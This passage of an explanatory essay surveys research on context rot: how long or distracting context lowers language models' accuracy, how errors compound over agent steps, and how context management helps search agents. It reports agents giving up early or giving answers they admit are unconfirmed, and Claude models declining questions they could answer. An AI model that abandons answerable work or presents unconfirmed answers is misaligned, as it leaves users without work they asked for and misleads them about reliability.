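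*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) found that competition between passages explained part of the loss in accuracy in much shorter inputs of about 1,500 tokens. The small model Phi-2 answered 52.5% of questions exactly right when given only the correct passage, and 24.5% when also given 19 strongly competing passages. Replacing 15 of the competitors with less relevant passages of the same length raised the score to only 30.5%. Most of the loss remains unexplained, but four strong competitors were still in the input, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a few are enough to cause much of the loss.

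### Irrelevant text and reasoning

Whether irrelevant text harms reasoning depends on the problem and the model. When Zhang and colleagues put their math problems after 64,000 tokens of news and Wikipedia prose, four of the five older models scored at most two points lower than they did without the filler. The fifth, GLM-4.7-FlashX, fell from 96% to 86%. Length alone evidently did little harm to most of these models when the problems were easy and each was presented in one piece.

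*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts that ask a model to process many items at once. Padding the items with noise more than doubled the length of the prompts but left success rates broadly the same.

The results differ on harder problems. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put text from Shakespeare's plays before Olympiad-level math problems. All five reasoning models they tested lost accuracy, from 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 9.8 for gpt-oss-120b. The models also reasoned less. The average length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell by about half, from 24,180 tokens to 11,876.

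The plays contain no rival answers, and in the reasoning the team inspected, the model briefly dismissed the extra text as irrelevant. Checking shrank the most. On an easier set of math problems, Qwen3-32B took about 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter.

Competition between similar passages does not readily explain this effect of irrelevant context, and length does not fully explain it either. When Rodionov and colleagues put a second math problem in the same message instead of Shakespeare, accuracy fell at least as much in all five models, even though a math problem is short. A few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer text shortened it further.

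Most of these controlled experiments used small or older models and inputs far below a million tokens. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over real-world graphs, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on inputs of up to 922,000 tokens. Gemini scored 71% at 200,000 tokens, 64% at 500,000 and 60% at 922,000, while Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, though Gemini's 11-point drop could be a real decline that the test was too small to confirm. The type of distractor had no clear effect on either model.

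## What it means for agents on long tasks

An AI agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, such as a web search, and the result goes into its context before the next step. The context grows as the agent works. A pessimist could argue that if models become less reliable as their context grows, agents will become less reliable the longer they work, and long tasks will stay out of reach.

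Agents may still do well on long tasks even if models become less reliable as their input grows. A small decline might not matter much, especially if the agent can correct its mistakes. Developers can also keep an agent's context short during a long task.

### How errors add up

Long tasks would be harder than short ones even without context rot, because they offer more chances to go wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula for this. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives:

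H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time. A model that gets 99.9% right can complete tasks of about 693 steps at the same rate. This tenfold increase in task length comes from an improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would look trivial on a test of single steps.

Context rot would break the assumption that the error rate per step stays constant. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and rises steadily, reaching 2% at step 100. The chance of having made no errors then falls to 50% after about 54 steps instead of 69. If the rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every 100 steps, the chance falls to 50% after about 285 steps instead of 693. A gradual decline therefore does more harm on longer tasks, but it doesn't rule them out.

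The formula also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, for example by running tests on their code. If an agent with 99% step accuracy caught and fixed nine out of ten errors, it would do about as well as one with 99.9% accuracy.

### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes over many steps, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds that number to a running total and replies with the new total. The team first tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

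All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. This measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes don't automatically lower it.

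Either the growing context or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, and it fell further as the team added errors. The history was equally long each time, so length cannot explain the additional drop.

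A model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that training teaches models to produce likely continuations, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

The smaller drop with an error-free history looks like context rot, but some of it may come from the sums getting a little harder, since the running total tends to move away from zero and is typically in the hundreds by turn 100. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was error-free, but did worse when it contained errors.

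Reasoning models largely avoided the problem. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The experiment also removed earlier reasoning from their context, which may have helped them handle each turn independently. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from their context reduced it.

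The team then measured how many words reasoning models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These results are from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they show that models of the same generation differed widely on a task where each step was trivial.

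Adding numbers is much simpler than most agents' work, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on three more realistic agent benchmarks. Reasoning also doesn't protect a model from every earlier error. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, playing *Pokémon*. In *Pokémon Red*, the player has to give a thirsty guard lemonade, but in a 2004 remake the guard wants tea. The agent wrongly believed that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. Breunig calls this "context poisoning," in which an error enters the context and the model can't recover from it. But the mistaken belief may have come from training, in which case a clean context might not have helped.

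### Search agents that stop early

Web research is a more realistic test. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave research questions to four large open-weight models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5. The models had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and could take up to 100 turns. The hardest questions were 100 sampled from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online.

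On BrowseComp, the models often gave up, or gave a wrong answer while acknowledging in their reasoning that they had not confirmed it. These two outcomes made up 45% to 58% of each model's runs, though none of the models ran out of context or turns. GLM-4.7 made only about 28 tool calls per question on average. Similarly, in Chroma's chat-history test, Claude models often declined to answer questions they had enough information to answer.

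Agents' accuracy fell sharply as their trajectories (the full record of their reasoning, tool calls and tool results) got longer. Confident wrong answers were more common in short trajectories. When agents failed in long ones, they mostly gave up or gave wrong answers they were unsure of.

Accuracy would fall with trajectory length even without context rot, because harder questions produce longer trajectories. An agent stops searching once it finds the answer, so long trajectories come disproportionately from questions it cannot easily answer.

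Xia and colleagues only partly address this problem. They ran each question five times and grouped the questions by how often the model answered correctly. Even on questions it got right at least four times out of five, the model often failed by giving up or giving an unsure answer. It could evidently answer those questions, so it had probably stopped too early. But the long context may not have been the reason, since an unlucky early search could also have misled it.

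They also used a model to label each step as "struggle" or not, based on signs such as repeated failed attempts. Among trajectories with a similar share of struggling steps, the longer ones still generally ended more often in giving up or an unsure wrong answer. This is better evidence, but at a similar share, longer trajectories contain more struggling steps. If half the steps fail, a 20-step search has 10 failures and a 60-step search has 30, and giving up after 30 may be reasonable. The labels also overlap with the outcome, because a step counted as struggling if the agent wrote that it still could not find the answer.

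Telling the agents to keep searching made almost no difference. With up to two such prompts per run, the share of BrowseComp runs in which GLM-4.7 gave up or gave an unsure, wrong answer fell from 58.2% to 57.8%.

### Keeping the context short

A stronger check is to shorten the context while keeping the questions the same. Developers routinely shorten contexts, using methods they call context management. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from September 2025, presents context rot as a gradual decline, not a "hard cliff." It attributes the decline mainly to the number of relationships between pairs of tokens, which grows with the square of the context length, and to training data, which contains fewer long texts than short ones. The guide has no measurements of its own and predates the models of 2026, so it's better evidence of how developers handle the problem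 than of how large the problem is now.

Anthropic recommends several remedies:

- **Compaction:** the model summarizes its context when the window is nearly full, then continues from the summary. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also keeps the five files it used most recently.
- **Clearing tool results:** the system removes the raw output of old tool calls.
- **Note-taking:** the agent writes notes to a file and reads them again later.
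- **Sub-agents:** a main agent gives parts of the task to other agents, each with its own context. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000.

Xia and colleagues tested seven versions of context management on Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. All seven raised both models' accuracy on BrowseComp by at least eight points. The table compares each model's best method with keeping everything in the context. Sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5, and summarizing whenever the context reached 32,000 tokens worked best for GLM-4.7.

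| Model and method | Correct | Gave up, or unsure and wrong | Ran out of turns or context | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, full context | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5, sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |
| GLM-4.7, full context | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0.0% | 27.7 |
| GLM-4.7, summaries | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 62.8 |

The questions were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain these gains. The agents' contexts had evidently been making them stop too early on some questions. But the agents made more than twice as many tool calls to achieve the gains. They gave up less often and gave fewer wrong answers they were unsure of, but this was mostly because more searches went unfinished, not because more answers were correct. The improvement was also smaller on an easier benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, where the same methods raised Qwen3.5 from 56.2% to 62.0%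 and GLM-4.7 from 56.0% to 57.8%.

Searches that stopped early would often have failed anyway. When Qwen3.5 summarized its context at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, it gave up or gave an unsure, wrong answer on 2.4% of BrowseComp questions, down from 20.2%. Accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, which is within the variation between runs, while the share of unfinished searches rose from 16.0% to 38.0%.

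The results also don't show that length itself caused the problem. A summary removes the details of failed searches along with thousands of tokens, so the benefit may come from removing discouraging or competing content. Xia and colleagues favor a similar explanation, that traces of failed searches build up and make the agent more likely to stop.

Some of the benefit may also come from doing more work. As an alternative to context management, the team ran Qwen3.5 eight times per question with its full context, discarded runs where it gave up or gave an unsure answer, and took the most common remaining answer. This scored 62.3% on BrowseComp. With the same number of tool calls, the best form of context management did better on BrowseComp, but repeated attempts did as well or better on xbench-DeepSearch.

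Context management can also do harm. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced all but the most recent tool results with short placeholders. They kept the agent's reasoning and let the agent reopen any page it had found. The effect depended on the model and on the search system that supplied its documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, the largest gain was 11.7 points, for a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model with a strong search system.

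Agents that already did well mostly gained little from hiding old results. On the same benchmark with the same search system, gpt-oss-120b's score went from 79.4% to 79.5%, and Tongyi-DeepResearch's fell from 80.7% to 79.6%. On GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, gpt-oss-120b lost 4.8 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max, a partial exception, gained 3.8 points on BrowseComp-Plus from a starting score of 80.5%, but at most one point on three live-web benchmarks.

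Attention weights help explain why hiding old results is often safe. Tool results made up more than 85% of the tokens in the agents' contexts but received about 26% of the attention in the three settings the team examined. The agents' reasoning received about 54%. Attention to tool results also dropped steeply after the most recent turn, so hiding older results mostly removed text that the model was hardly using.

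Stronger agents seem to make better use of old results, so hiding those results can hurt them more. For the mid-sized Qwen model, hiding results fixed about three wrong answers for every correct answer it spoiled. For gpt-oss-120b, it fixed about as many as it spoiled, so the score barely changed even though individual answers did. In its guide, Anthropic calls clearing tool results one of the safest forms of compaction and asks why an agent would need to see an old result again. A strong agent may need to because the result still contains evidence it would use.

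A more selective approach is to let the agent decide what to keep. In *LongSeeker*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to manage its own context at every step. It can summarize any part of its history, keep an exact excerpt, delete a step, or go back to an earlier point and leave a note about why the search failed. LongSeeker scored 61.5% on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.2% for Tongyi DeepResearch. But the team also trained it on 10,000 example searches by a larger model, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from context management.

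Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models searching for facts. Xia and colleagues left out closed models because their developers usually encrypt the reasoning. They also caution that the failures may look different in other areas, such as software development.

### What time horizons measure

The best evidence on how long a task agents can complete comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and compares those times with models' success rates. Its main measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

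Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. On METR's original plot, time horizons doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, and METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. If longer tasks only had more steps and the formula above applied, the error rate per step would have to fall about eightfold a year to keep up with the original trend.

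These figures don't measure context rot or rule it out, because a time horizon is measured in hours of human work, not tokens. A bug that takes a programmer three days to fix might require the agent to read only a few files, while a log search that takes a person an hour might fill most of the agent's context window. An agent can also summarize its work or divide it among sub-agents, so no single context has to hold the whole task. A model could therefore have severe context rot and still have a long time horizon.

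But the figures do count against the conclusion that context rot keeps long tasks out of reach, because progress continued as the tasks got longer. Context rot may still make agents slower, more expensive or less reliable, and a 50% success rate is too low for many uses.

Progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over fully to other work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument need not involve a long context, so weak judgment is a likelier explanation for that result than context rot.
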